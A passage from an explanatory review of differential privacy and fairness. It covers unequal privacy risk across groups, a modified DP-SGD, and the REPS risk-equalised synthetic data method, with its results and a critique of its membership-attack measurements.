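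It is less clear which groups should get the stronger guarantee. Feldman suggests that a developer could use different values of ε for different subgroups to even out the loss of accuracy, if the benefit justifies the extra privacy risk. A rare group would then get a higher ε, which would let the model learn more from its records but weaken the protection of records that are often the most exposed already. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that giving more weight to badly served groups would widen the gap in privacy.

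*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) instead modifies DP-SGD to make the risk more equal between groups. Under the same formal guarantee, the modified version had the smallest differences in group risk on all four datasets tested. Accuracy hardly changed on the two tabular datasets. On MNIST and a set of face photographs, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by about 2%, and the modified version lowered it by about another 2%.

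### Risk-equalised synthetic data

Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, give the most unusual records stronger protection than the rest. Their method, REPS, is for organisations that want to release synthetic records in place of real ones. It works like this:

1. Spend a tenth of the total ε on noisy counts of how common each value is in each column.
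2. Use the counts to give every record a rarity score, which is high if many of its values are rare.
3. Give the 90% of records with the lowest scores a weight of 1, and the others a lower weight that falls as the score rises.
4. Spend the remaining ε on noisy statistics in which each record counts according to its weight, and generate the synthetic records from these.

A record's privacy loss in step 4 is proportional to its weight. With a total ε of 4, step 1 uses 0.4 and step 4 uses 3.6, so a record with a weight of 0.25 has an ε of at most 0.4 + 0.25 × 3.6 = 1.3. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limits the true-positive rate to about 0.37%, compared with 5.5% for a record with full weight. No record's ε exceeds the total, and protecting the unusual records requires no extra noise.

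Only people who score as unusual get the stronger guarantee. The scoring treats each column separately, so it can miss a rare combination of common values, such as a young patient with a disease common in old age.

Asiaee and colleagues compared REPS with a method that gives every record the same weight. They measured attacks on the most unusual tenth of records, and tested usefulness by training a classifier on the synthetic data and calculating its AUC on real data. These are the results at ε = 4:

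| Dataset | Attack advantage, equal weights | Attack advantage, REPS | Usefulness, equal weights | Usefulness, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data with added outliers | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
| Breast cancer | 0.574 | 0.558 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
| Census income | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| German credit | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The improvements were small and, on the real datasets, inconsistent. At ε = 1, the advantage on the census data rose from 0.650 to 0.664 with REPS. On the breast cancer data it fell from 0.568 to 0.559, but usefulness also fell, from 0.914 to 0.821.

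On the simulated data, giving the same set of lower weights to random records reduced the advantage only to 0.752, so it mattered which records had less influence. Removing the highest-scoring records reduced the advantage to 0.720, but usefulness fell to 0.690.

The attack figures have a more serious problem. On the simulated data at ε = 0.5, the reported advantage was about 0.66 with either method, but differential privacy allows at most 0.24. The attack was probably detecting some difference between members and non-members other than membership itself. It compared each record with a reference set taken from the test data, and if the non-members came from the same set, that alone could have made them look different. The results are therefore weak evidence that REPS reduces exposure in practice.

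The formal guarantee does not depend on these measurements, but it requires the developer to choose the weighting rule without looking at the private data. In the experiments, the researchers tuned the rule on held-out records and did not count the tuning towards ε.

REPS has the same trade-off, because reducing a record's influence protects the person but makes the synthetic data less faithful to people like them. Asiaee and colleagues recommend treating the strength of the weighting as a policy decision and reporting how useful the data are for each subgroup.

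Yu and colleagues suggest that collecting more data from badly served groups could improve both privacy and accuracy. In Feldman's example, increasing a group's records from 10,000 to 50,000 reduces the minimum increase in error from protecting privacy from 3.5 points to 1.5, and the lowest achievable error from 11.3% to 1.8%. Additional similar records can also mask one another (section 6). But for a disease with only a few dozen known patients, there may be no more data to collect.
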